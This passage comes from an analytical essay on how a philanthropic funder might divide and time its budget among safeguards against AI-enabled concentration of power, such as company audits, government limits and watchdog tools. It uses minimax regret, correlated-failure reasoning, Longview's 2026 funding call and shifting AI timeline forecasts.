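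Minimax regret always splits in such cases, and the shares follow from a short argument. Say that share *s* of the budget goes to option A and the rest to option B. In scenarios where A is better, the funder loses out only on the money it gave to B, so its largest regret is (1 − *s*) × (B's largest regret). In scenarios where B is better, it is *s* × (A's largest regret). Raising *s* lowers one of these figures and raises the other, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal. Solving for *s* gives:

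share of A = (B's largest regret) ÷ (A's largest regret + B's largest regret)

The remaining regret is the product of the two safeguards' largest regrets divided by their sum. Audits and limits each have a largest regret of 12, so each gets half the money and the remaining regret is 144 ÷ 24 = 6.

If the choice were only between audits and watchdog tools, the largest regret would be 6 for audits and 7 for watchdog tools, so audits would get 7 ÷ 13, or 54%, of the budget. If it were only between limits and watchdog tools, limits would get 55%. Watchdog tools would therefore get nearly half the budget when paired with either of the other safeguards, but they get nothing when all three are available.

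Manski justifies a split as a way to balance two errors, choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better. A split always makes one of these errors in part, but it limits how large the error can be. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes this as not putting all the eggs in one basket. Manski's *2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture* shows that minimax regret also leads to a split in a large class of nonlinear problems.

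Maximin splits the budget less often. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, shows that if both options can have their worst results in the same scenario, maximin puts the whole budget on the one whose worst result is less bad. It may split when the worst results fall in different scenarios, as they do for the funder, because audits do worst in the executive takeover and limits in the company takeover.

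The rule also applies when the result of one option is known. In an example from Manski, pupils at a school complete 2.7 grades of high school on average under the present curriculum, while under a new programme the average could be anything from 0 to 4. The new programme could gain 1.3 grades or lose 2.7, so under minimax regret 1.3 ÷ (1.3 + 2.7), or 32.5%, of the pupils would get it. If a funder were choosing only between audits and keeping its money, and audits could gain 10 points or lose 4, it would spend 10 ÷ (10 + 4), or 71%, of its budget on audits. Under maximin it would spend nothing.

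All of this assumes that effects are proportional to spending. The assumption is safe with x-pox because each patient lives or dies separately, so treating half the patients correctly saves half of them. But if auditors examine half of the leading AI companies, insiders at one of the others could still take control of the whole country. Manski warns of a similar problem in climate policy, where governments could apply different rules to different emitters but everyone would share the resulting climate.

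### Three reasons to split

People may recommend a portfolio because they want to hedge, dislike unknown odds, or expect diminishing returns. These reasons can lead to very different portfolios.

Hedging makes the result more even across scenarios, but it doesn't raise the average. Suppose the funder trusts its probabilities and cares only about making lasting power concentration less likely. Cutting the risk by 10 percentage points in a scenario with a 50% chance lowers the overall risk by 5 points, the same as cutting it by 5 points in every scenario. Evenness therefore has no value to this funder, and if each safeguard's effect is proportional to its funding, the funder should put the whole budget into the one with the highest expected value. The same reasoning is the usual argument against diversification by small donors.

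With the earlier guess of 50%, 25% and 25%, audits have an expected value of 4.25 and the half-and-half split has 2.88, so the hedge lowers expected value by about 1.4 points. A funder might accept this loss because it thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, or because its board would not tolerate a visible backfire. These motives may be respectable, but hedging for these reasons does not reduce the overall risk.

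Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, gives the funder a reason to hedge even if it cares only about the overall risk. Suppose again that the funder is confident only that each scenario has at least a 20% chance. Depending on the probabilities, the expected value of audits then ranges from −0.2 to 5.4, while that of the half-and-half split ranges from 2.1 to 3.1. A funder that doesn't want to rely on its guess about the scenarios' probabilities might therefore prefer the split.

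For watchdog tools, however, the range is 2.6 to 3.4, which is better at both ends. To get the highest guaranteed expected value, a funder would put 91% of its budget on watchdog tools and 9% on limits. To minimize its highest expected regret, it would put 92% on watchdog tools and 8% on audits. The two rules produced completely different allocations to watchdog tools when any scenario could be certain, but they produce almost the same allocation once the funder excludes such extreme probabilities. The gains over simpler portfolios are small, though. The highest expected regret is 5.2 for the 92% mixture, compared with 5.3 for the half-and-half split and 5.4 for watchdog tools alone.

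Diminishing returns would persuade even a funder who was sure of its probabilities and had no fear of backfire. The first auditors a funder pays for will probably look at the most suspicious evidence, and the fiftieth will find less to do. Suppose that effects grow with the square root of spending:

payoff = (payoff for the whole budget) × √(share of the budget)

A quarter of the budget then buys half the effect. Suppose also that the funder gives the company takeover a 60% chance and the other scenarios 20% each. If it spent everything on one safeguard, the expected value would be 5.4 for audits, 0.8 for limits and 3 for watchdog tools. The best division is the one where the last pound spent on each safeguard achieves the same amount, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving a pound. With square-root returns, this makes the shares proportional to the squares of the expected values:

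5.4² : 0.8² : 3² = 29.16 : 0.64 : 9

A risk-neutral funder, who cares only about expected value, therefore spends about 75% on audits, 2% on limits and 23% on watchdog tools. This split has an expected value of 6.2, compared with 5.4 for audits alone. If effects were proportional to spending, the same funder would spend everything on audits.

But this portfolio still raises the risk in the executive takeover by about 1.5 points, because the funder chose the shares to increase the average, not to offset any harm. A board that hears "we have diversified" might reasonably assume it is protected against this, so the funder should say why it split the budget.

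The square-root assumption can also overstate the benefit of splitting the budget. If the funder listed audits of training data and audits of finished models as two safeguards, and gave each the full score for audits, dividing the audit money between them would appear to increase its effect by 41%. The gain would be real only if the two kinds of audit did different work and didn't compete for the same people. Half the money can also buy much less than half the protection, because an audit team with half the staff it needs may never get through a company's code.

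### Can a portfolio be good if none of its parts is?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, makes the general case for offsetting one project's possible harm with another's benefit. Its example uses three charitable programmes. One saves human lives but might harm animals, for instance because the people it saves eat meat. The others help farmed animals and wild animals. The post gives each programme a range of possible effects on each group, and the worst cases, in invented units, are:

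| Worst case | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human health, per unit of money | 100 | −300 | −50 | −250 |
| Farmed animals, per unit | −10 | 100 | −100 | −10 |
| Wild animals, per unit | −10 | −10 | 100 | 80 |
| Portfolio of 1, 4 and 5 units | 10 | 50 | 50 | 110 |

Each programme might harm somebody, but the portfolio helps all three groups even in the worst case. The post concludes that doing nothing is no longer defensible. It also favours portfolios that do good on every view the donor finds plausible, though more as a personal preference than a requirement.

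A commenter named Nicolas replied with a short proof using the totals in the last column. If the effects on the three groups can be added, the portfolio's total is the sum of each programme's total multiplied by the money spent on it. A portfolio that is good for every group has a positive total, so at least one programme in it must also have a positive total. Here it is the wild-animal programme, with a worst total of 80. Nicolas asked why the donor shouldn't give everything to that programme.

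The post conceded the point for donors who can add the effects and care only about the expected total. Some donors can't add them, because they have no common scale for the welfare of people and chickens. Another reason in the post, that the worst cases need not happen together, applies more directly to power concentration. Two projects might each have an effect of anywhere from −1 to 2, but if one effect always equals 1 minus the other, they always add up to 1.

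The funder's table has a less perfect version of this structure. A programme's effects on people, farmed animals and wild animals all happen, so it makes sense to add them, but only one of the three columns in the funder's table will happen. Audits score −4 only if a head of government tries to take over, and limits score −2 only if company insiders do. If both payoffs could occur at once, the half-and-half split could score −3. Because they can't, the split never scores below 1.5, although neither audits nor limits are safe alone. The proof therefore doesn't cover this case.

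A version of Nicolas's argument does apply once the funder settles on a single set of probabilities. The expected value of the split is then the average of the expected values of audits alone and limits alone, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the split. Audits do better if a company takeover is likely enough, and limits do better if an executive takeover is likely enough. The funder buys both because it doesn't know which set of probabilities is right.

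The hedge also depends on how badly the safeguards backfire. If the true score for audits in the executive takeover were below −8, the benefit from limits would no longer offset the harm. One of the three judges gave −12 as the lowest plausible score, and at that score the half-and-half split would add 2 points of risk. A funder relying on this hedge has a much stronger reason to investigate that score than one buying only watchdog tools.

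### Safeguards that fail together

The payoffs also don't show whether safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose two safeguards each fail 50% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 25% of the time. If both depend on the same political support and fail only when it disappears, they fail together 50% of the time, so the second adds no protection against a total failure.

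Defence in depth is the engineering practice of using several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the idea to techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once only once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail at once 10% of the time, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be safer. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general ways of failing, such as developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, and tentatively found that many of the techniques share weaknesses.

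They conclude that a technique is especially valuable if it fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. Suppose a funder already has a safeguard that fails half the time and can add one of two others. The first fails in 40% of all cases, but only in cases where the existing safeguard also fails. The second fails 60% of the time, independently of the existing one. Both safeguards would fail in 40% of cases if the funder added the first option, but in only 30% if it added the second.

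Partial dependence does nearly as much damage as complete dependence. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a change of government destroys both safeguards, and that otherwise each has an independent one-in-six chance of failing. Each still fails half the time overall, but both fail in about 42% of cases, much closer to the 50% expected under complete dependence than to the 25% expected under independence.

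The effect of shared failures depends on whether the safeguards are substitutes. If either one could stop a takeover on its own, independent failures raise the chance of protection from 50% to 75%. If each lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points whenever it works, shared failures leave the average reduction unchanged but make it more likely that the funder gets no reduction at all.

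The funder can represent a shared cause of failure by adding columns. Audits and limits both need government action, so suppose they depend on a single law with a 50% chance of passing. If the original scores are averages over the two possibilities, audits and limits score double when the law passes, including where they backfire, and zero when it doesn't. Watchdog tools score the same either way. Splitting each of the three scenarios by whether the law passes gives six columns.

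A funder using maximin would now spend the whole budget on watchdog tools, because any money spent elsewhere could be wasted. The guaranteed result falls from 2.76 to 2. A funder using minimax regret would still divide the whole budget between audits and limits, because the largest regrets occur when the law passes. That split hedges against uncertainty about who will seize power, but not against parliament refusing to act.

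### Is better information an independent safeguard?

Watchdog tools are the obvious way to diversify if their success doesn't depend on politics. In a short note from April 2026, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, Hadshar argues that it mostly doesn't. She calls epistemic interventions, such as AI tools for tracing a claim's source or investigating public records, "approximately uncorrelated with other intervention classes". Many other safeguards work through government or AI company policies, and all of those could fail if conditions became unfavorable to such policies.

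The note took half an hour to write and makes only the optimistic case, leaving the pessimistic one to others. Its best argument is that a team can build these tools without having to pass a law or persuade a chief executive. Some need wide adoption to be useful, but others would help even if only a few journalists, lawyers or economists used them. If a hostile parliament blocked audits and limits, a newspaper could still use software that searches procurement records.

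The watchdog tools seem less likely to keep working independently once somebody is trying to take power. Hadshar expects informed citizens to embolden courts and legislatures, and to deny a leader the majority needed to expand executive power legally, so the tools would help partly through government. If a president has already captured the courts, that disables both the limits and one of the main ways the tools help.

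A would-be autocrat also has reasons to attack both the press and the courts. Scholars disagree about which he attacks first, but the order matters less for whether the two safeguards fail independently than the fact that one government attacks both, often within a few years.

Company power is another shared cause. Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours opens with a scenario in which a handful of oligarchs decide American foreign policy and investment while shaping the information environment. Longview Philanthropy also lists the information environment and mass culture among the things that those who control AI could strongly influence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies bend regulation to their own interests with governments' help. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and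 that the national interest is at stake. If companies weaken regulation partly by winning public arguments, then a poor information environment and weak rules have a common cause.

But the same evidence can support Hadshar's priorities. If bad arguments help to defeat regulation, tools that expose them could make audits and limits more likely to succeed. The safeguards would then be correlated because one helps the others, and the funder should score the combination higher than the sum of its parts. The funder's table can't show this because it adds the payoffs.

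Safeguards that rely on the same technology may also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI systems write, defend and test. It cites evidence from many pairs of models that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. An auditor and a newspaper that both rely on one leading company's model could therefore miss the same hidden loyalty. Buying from different companies would help, but less than it would if their models' errors were independent.

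Hadshar's claim is convincing for the stage when people build and adopt the tools, but much less so during an actual takeover. Suppose audits and limits always fail together, half the time. If watchdog tools also fail half the time, independently, all three fail in 25% of cases. If watchdog tools instead fail 70% of the time when the others fail, and 30% when they don't, all three fail in 35% of cases, which is still better than the 50% without watchdog tools. The tools would remain useful for diversifying, but the funder should not count on them to work when the other safeguards fail.

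### A real portfolio

Longview Philanthropy, a large funder, invited proposals in twelve areas in its 2026 funding call, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. Longview says it wants a wide portfolio because it expects current understanding to prove "incomplete and partly wrong," which is an argument from deep uncertainty.

The call also requires every proposal to be targeted, but Longview uses the word in a different sense from the funder's table. Longview wants projects that address extreme power concentration itself, through a specific mechanism or defence, rather than AI safety or inequality in general. A tool that helped journalists expose any kind of power grab could be both targeted in this sense and cross-cutting. Each project can be narrow because the collection of projects provides the breadth.

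The areas can be sorted by whose cooperation they need most:

| Main route | Areas in the call |
|---|---|
| AI companies | AI integrity and secret loyalties; company policies; law-following AI |
| Governments | Oversight of government AI; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance; political economy; building computing capacity in democracies |
| Outside groups | Situation monitoring; AI tools for citizens |
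| Support for the other areas | Foundational research; field-building |

Some of these placements are debatable. Developers have to train law-following AI, but a government may have to require it. Technical work on privacy could limit surveillance without a new law, and building computing capacity needs company investment as well as government support. Even so, eight of the twelve areas depend mainly on companies or governments, and only two could reduce the risk fairly directly without either. The twelve areas therefore amount to far fewer than twelve independent bets.

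This dependence on consent is most troublesome in the takeover scenarios. Work that needs a company's consent is least likely to survive if that company's leaders seize power, and work that needs the government's consent is least likely to survive an executive takeover. Funding both kinds is a hedge as long as one of the two institutions stays sound, but a much weaker one if a president and an AI company act together, which is one of the two largest routes to power concentration in nonplus's forecast.

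Longview asks each applicant how their own project could fail, be misused or backfire, and it warns that methods for checking AI integrity could become tools for state control over how companies train their models. Longview doesn't say in the call how it will divide the money among the areas or account for failures they share. A funder could also ask each applicant which companies, officials or laws the project cannot do without. It could then add up the grants that depend on each one and see how much of the portfolio would be lost if, for example, a ministry stopped cooperating.

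## When to bet on the likeliest scenario

A portfolio as wide as Longview's suits a funder who doesn't trust any estimate of which scenario is most likely. A funder who trusts such an estimate may prefer a concentrated bet, which puts all or most of the budget on the safeguard best suited to one scenario. With the hypothetical funder's invented scores, this bet can make sense even if that scenario isn't very likely.

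Let *p* be the probability of a company takeover, and split the rest equally between the executive takeover and gradual entrenchment. The expected values are then:

- Company audits: 10*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) = 11.5*p* − 1.5
- Government limits: −2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 7*p*
- Watchdog tools: 3*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3

Watchdog tools are worth 3 points at any *p*, because their score in the company takeover equals the average of their other two scores. Limits fall to 3 when *p* is 0.29, and audits rise to 3 when *p* is 0.39.

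| Probability of company takeover | Audits | Limits | Watchdog tools | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3 | Limits |
| 33% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3 | Watchdog tools |
| 40% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3 | Audits |
| 50% | 4.25 | 1.5 | 3 | Audits |
| 70% | 6.55 | 0.1 | 3 | Audits |

Watchdog tools therefore have the highest expected value only when the probability of the company takeover is between 29% and 39%. At 45%, a funder thinks the takeover will probably not happen, but audits still have the highest expected value. For the executive takeover, with the remaining probability again split equally, limits have the highest expected value when its probability is above 37%.

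The break-even point depends on the scores and on how the remaining probability is split. Replacing the score of −4 for audits in the executive takeover with Judge A's best guess of −7 would raise the break-even point for audits from 39% to 46%, while using Judge C's −1 would lower it to 30%. With the original scores, the break-even point would be 30% if all the remaining probability went to gradual entrenchment and 50% if it all went to the executive takeover.

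Just above the break-even point, there is very little to gain. At 40%, audits beat watchdog tools by 0.1 points on average, but the funder's payoff in the executive takeover falls from 2 to −4. Few boards would want that trade. At 60%, the average advantage is 2.4 points, which makes the trade worth debating.

### Circumstances that favour a bet

Diminishing returns normally give a large funder a reason to split its money even if it is sure of its probabilities, but they hardly affect a small donor. The economist Steven Landsburg made the best-known version of this argument in *Slate* in 1997. If someone gives $100 to the charity CARE because it seems the best use of the money, hunger remains about as large a problem, so the next $100 should go to CARE as well. Switching to a second charity would make sense only if the first gift had solved a noticeable part of the problem.

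Suppose, using invented figures, that a donor's first choice is audits, that other funders already spend $100 million on them, and that their effect grows with the square root of total spending. If the donor adds $100,000, the return on the next dollar falls by 0.05%, so audits are still the better choice after all the money is spent, unless the second choice was almost exactly as good. Adding $50 million would lower the return by 18%, which could easily make the second choice better.

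Probably few donors in this field are small in the relevant sense. Longview's typical grants start at $100,000, and 80,000 Hours reports that few people have tried anything yet, so a donor with $1 million could be the main supporter of a line of work. Small donors who follow the same advice can also add up to a large one. If 500 people read the same article and each gives $100,000 to audits, assuming nobody else will, together they give $50 million.

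If a project achieves nothing below a minimum size, any funder, however wealthy, has a reason to concentrate its spending. Suppose an audit team needs 60% of the hypothetical funder's budget before it can properly examine even one company. Splitting the budget equally between audits and limits then buys no auditing. The funder gets only half of the limits, with payoffs of −1, 4 and 1, so a portfolio that was meant to lower the risk in every scenario now raises it in the company takeover.

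But a minimum size doesn't usually require spending the whole budget. If effects are proportional to spending once the minimum is met, putting 60% into audits and 40% into limits gives payoffs of 5.2, 0.8 and 1.4. All three stay positive until audits take two-thirds of the budget. Applicants also have an incentive to overstate their minimum. And two funders can share the cost of a project that neither can afford alone.

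Special expertise can lower the break-even probability. A funder whose staff used to secure AI models may be better at telling which audit teams are good and which only seem good. If that raised the score for audits in the company takeover from 10 to 12, audits would come out ahead when the probability of that scenario was above 33%, instead of 39%. But the same staff are likely to overestimate the danger they spent their careers on. Knowing how to find a hidden loyalty also wouldn't help them predict how a president would use the auditors against a company, so the −4 would stay the same.

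What other funders have bought can matter more than any of this, because the outcome depends on everyone's spending together. Suppose another funder with the same budget has spent all of it on limits, and the payoffs simply add up. The hypothetical funder can then compare three ways of adding its own money:

| Added to the other funder's limits | Company takeover | Executive takeover | Gradual entrenchment |
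|---|---|---|---|
| All on audits | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Half audits, half limits | 2 | 10 | 3.5 |
| All on watchdog tools | 1 | 10 | 6 |

The grant to audits gives the field as a whole the best worst case of the three, even though it is a concentrated bet when seen alone. The funder can choose it without being confident that a company takeover is likely. However, it is hard to find out what other funders are doing, because grants are often private. The other funder may also stop, and several funders may each assume that somebody else has covered the executive takeover.

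### Probability times what can be changed

The best purchase is sometimes the one that suits a less likely scenario. Suppose the funder gives gradual entrenchment a 50% chance, the company takeover 40% and the executive takeover 10%. Audits score only 1 in gradual entrenchment, but they suit the company takeover, and their expected value is the highest at 4.1, compared with 3.4 for watchdog tools and 1.0 for limits.

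To see why, compare audits with watchdog tools one scenario at a time. The weight each scenario deserves in that comparison is:

weight = probability of the scenario × difference the choice makes there

Audits are 7 points better in the company takeover, which at 40% probability adds 2.8 points to their expected advantage. They are 3 points worse in gradual entrenchment, which at 50% probability subtracts 1.5. The executive takeover subtracts another 0.6, leaving audits ahead by 0.7. A scenario that no safeguard could affect would have zero weight in the comparison, even if it were almost certain to occur.

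The same money changes the outcome much more in some scenarios than in others, perhaps because few people are working on them or because the outcome is finely balanced. A good estimate of the payoff already includes this leverage. A funder would count neglect twice by scoring audits at 10 partly because nobody else pays for them, and then doubling the weight of the company takeover scenario because it is neglected.

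Leverage can justify attention to quite unlikely scenarios, but their expected value then depends heavily on small differences in probability. A payoff of 40 points in a scenario with a 1% chance contributes 0.4 to the expected value, as much as a payoff of 4 points in a scenario with a 10% chance. If the true probability of the first scenario is 2%, its contribution doubles to 0.8, and if it's 0.1%, the contribution falls to 0.04. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart for an event with no precedent. The estimate of how much can be done about the scenario may also be biased, because it usually comes from whoever proposed the scenario.

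### What funders have said about betting

In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky described the approach to risk at Open Philanthropy, an American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, as "hits-based giving". The idea comes from venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. He credited philanthropy with a part in the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, and argued that a funder who demands strong evidence or expert consensus before every grant will miss such opportunities.

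A venture capitalist can lose only the money invested, but a safeguard that backfires can leave people worse off than if it had never been funded. A project with a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 10 points, and no effect otherwise, cuts it by 1 point on average. If failure adds more than 1.1 points, the project raises the risk on average. Hits-based giving therefore supports bold spending on projects that do no harm when they fail. A prototype tool for investigative reporters probably does no harm if nobody adopts it, but audits do harm if they help a president subdue an AI company.

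Later in 2016, Karnofsky set out "worldview diversification", which sounds like the opposite policy. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs, for example about how much animal suffering or the interests of people in the far future count, that favours one kind of giving. Open Philanthropy decided to put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. It argued that this made sense when uncertainty was deep and each worldview offered strongly diminishing returns. It also cited practical benefits, such as building knowledge in several fields in case its opinions changed.

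The two policies are compatible because a funder can divide its money among worldviews and then place risky bets within each. But the argument for dividing it doesn't fully apply to the three scenarios, which are competing predictions about a single outcome that the hypothetical funder values the same way in each. The funder will eventually learn whether the threat came from a company or a president, whereas a disagreement about animals may never end. The practical benefits of dividing the money still apply, as do diminishing returns if the funder is large enough to face them.

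### How well can anyone know what is likeliest?

A funder can bet on a scenario without knowing its probability precisely. If it thinks *p* is equally likely to be 30% or 60%, the average is 45%, and audits have an expected value of 3.7 as before. But when estimates are rough, the scenario ranked most likely is also the one whose probability the funder is most likely to have overestimated, so the funder should lower that estimate somewhat.

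Nobody has a track record of predicting AI-enabled coups, but people have been forecasting the arrival of advanced AI for years. Their record gives some idea of how much to trust forecasts in this area.

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning for a single date. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of early dates, for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the time, the forecast implied a 28% chance that such AI would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. Planning only for the likeliest term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord's own range was wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

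Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, by which he means giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would warrant, because society would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to "actively betting on it coming early", and that they neglect projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or building an organisation. He admits that the whole portfolio of their work is hard to see.

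Ord put about a 20% chance on transformative AI (AI that dramatically changes civilisation) arriving within five years. A five-year project that becomes worthless if AI arrives first therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is the better choice if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as good as a quick project. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, which would make many slow projects worthwhile.

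In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the uncertainty is wide but thinks most people should still focus on AI arriving early. He argues that early arrival is more dangerous and that plans for it are easier to target because less will have changed. He also argues that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival transfers less well. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, so a five-year project would have to be twice as good as a quick one to be worth choosing.

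By November the forecasts had moved again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that an AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

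The same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in 2025, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which the group later revised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

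The group deserves credit for publishing all this and changing their minds quickly, but a funder who had fixed a five-year budget on the August forecast would have seen it go out of date within three months. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. By November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. This swing wasn't unusual. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why experts had come to expect AI later, and opinion swung back before the video was out.

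Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies generally expected too much, and only slightly. This is a reason to give early arrival more weight now than Ord did in March, but not to plan for it alone, particularly since Lifland and colleagues could not settle on why their model had failed.

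In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as that forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view of what follows from fast progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think society will be transformed only as fast as people and organisations change. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad portfolio of defences, with more effort on resilience, which they call the most neglected part.

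The disagreement matters differently in each of the funder's scenarios. An executive takeover needs AI in the army and the ministries, and gradual entrenchment needs it throughout the economy. If organisations adopt AI slowly, both may come years after the technology is ready, which would give courts and journalists time to prepare. A company takeover could begin inside a single firm that already uses its best models for its own work, so slow adoption elsewhere offers less protection at the start. The insiders would still eventually need their models to spread beyond the firm.

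Experts disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50% and the researcher Ege Erdil at about 20%. Both think even a 20% chance warrants a serious plan, which seems right, but a difference of 30 points is easily enough to reverse a choice that depends on whether the probability is above a break-even point.

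### A date does not say who takes power

Even a perfect forecast of when advanced AI will arrive would leave the hypothetical funder's main question open. If developers in the *AI 2027* scenario succeed in aligning the AI, so that it does what they intend, then according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, power ends up by default with a few dozen or so technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch, a group too divided to be a complete dictatorship. In Kastner's story, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, a company's chief executive quietly takes over, which the project remarked "didn't quite happen" in *AI 2027*. The same forecasters can therefore tell stories of rapid progress in which different people gain power, and each story would favour different safeguards.

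To use a date, the funder has to say how the likely culprit depends on it:

probability of company takeover = (chance AI comes early × chance of company takeover if early) + (chance AI comes late × chance of company takeover if late)

Suppose a company takeover has a 45% chance if AI comes early, because governments would have had little time to respond, and a 25% chance if it comes late. All numbers in this example are invented. When the chance of early arrival is 30%, the overall probability of a company takeover is 31%. If a new forecast raises the chance of early arrival to 80%, the overall probability rises to 41%. The funder should then switch from watchdog tools to audits, but the expected gain from switching is only about 0.2 points. If a company takeover were equally likely at either date, the new forecast would not change the probability of a takeover.

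A forecast of early arrival can make a company takeover more likely but also make audits a worse choice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that government backing for the audits comes too late for them to have any effect, good or bad. That halves every score for audits and raises the break-even point from 39% to 65%. Watchdog tools would lose less value if a team could build them within months, though courts would still need time to adopt them.

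Targeted safeguards may be out of date if advanced AI arrives late. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, several elections will have passed, and public opinion about AI may be unrecognisable. An audit agreement with today's leading firms could be of little use by then, but auditors trained this year could still be useful if somebody kept employing them.

### When "no regret" measures are too weak

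Watchdog tools appeal to a funder who can't settle any of these questions, because they help in every scenario. In his newsletter *Import AI 405* of 24 March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) lists similar policies he had supported because they would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived. They include independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, better security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and electricity. Clark calls them minimal "no regret" actions, but says they would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

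Clark uses the phrase in a non-technical sense, to mean that nobody would be sorry to have taken these actions. In a decision table, regret also counts what a better option would have achieved. Watchdog tools never backfire in the hypothetical funder's table, but their regret in the company takeover scenario is 7. With the 40% starting risk used earlier, they would leave a 37% chance of lasting company control. Clark has this kind of shortfall in mind, though he was discussing powerful AI in general, not power grabs.

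Clark's examples of stronger action are measures people might regret if AI came late. Companies could adopt security so strict that it made their employees miserable, which would slow progress and might lead the companies to abandon the precautions later. Governments could require outside tests before any model's release, but this would be costly and could provoke a backlash like the one Clark saw in the debate over California's proposed AI safety law, SB 1047. Campaigners could dramatise particular misuses of AI, but people might ignore later warnings if the harm failed to appear, and the demonstrations might give someone the idea of misusing AI in those ways.

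Clark leaves the choice open, and his argument alone doesn't support a bet. Weak measures may well be insufficient, but a drastic measure is better only if its expected benefit is higher after accounting for backlash. The large risk that remains with watchdog tools isn't enough reason to fund audits. Clark's argument does show that "helps in every scenario" is too low a standard on its own. A funder who applies it to every grant could assemble a portfolio that nobody objects to but that does little to prevent power concentration.

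### A short test

Before making a concentrated bet, a funder can ask four questions in order:

1. Have other funders already covered the scenarios where this safeguard does badly? If they have, the grant balances the field, and the funder can skip the next question.
2. Is the lowest probability the funder could defend for its chosen scenario still above the break-even point, using the less favourable of the judges' best guesses?
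3. Will the safeguard be ready in time, at a size the funder can afford?
4. If a different scenario occurs and the safeguard backfires, would the funder still be willing to defend the decision in public?

If the answer to any question after the first is no, the money should stay spread out. The second question is a stricter test than expected value, because someone who fully trusted the average probability would only need it to be above the break-even point. The extra margin allows for the tendency to overrate whichever scenario looks most likely.

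Suppose the hypothetical funder's best guess for the probability of the company takeover is 50%, but it can't rule out anything between 30% and 60%, and it knows of nobody else paying for limits. With Judge A's score of −7 for audits in the executive takeover, the break-even point is 46%. The funder's lowest figure, 30%, is below that, so the bet on audits fails the second question. It would pass if the funder found good reason to rule out probabilities below 46%, or if another funder bought limits on a similar scale.

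## What to fund now, what to hold back and when to switch

A funder that can't justify a bet on audits today might be able to in a year, when it knows more about who is gaining power. So far the hypothetical funder has spent its whole budget at once. If it can keep some back, it has to decide how much to keep, what would make it spend the rest, and how long it can safely wait.

### What waiting is worth

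Suppose the funder thinks the three scenarios are equally likely. If it spends everything now, its best single safeguard is watchdog tools, with an expected value of 3.00. If it could learn which scenario was unfolding before spending anything, it would buy audits in the company takeover, limits in the executive takeover and watchdog tools in gradual entrenchment. The expected value would then be (10 + 8 + 4) ÷ 3 = 7.33.

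But safeguards may achieve less if they start late. Since 3.00 is 41% of 7.33, waiting is better unless the delay reduces a safeguard's effect by more than 59%.

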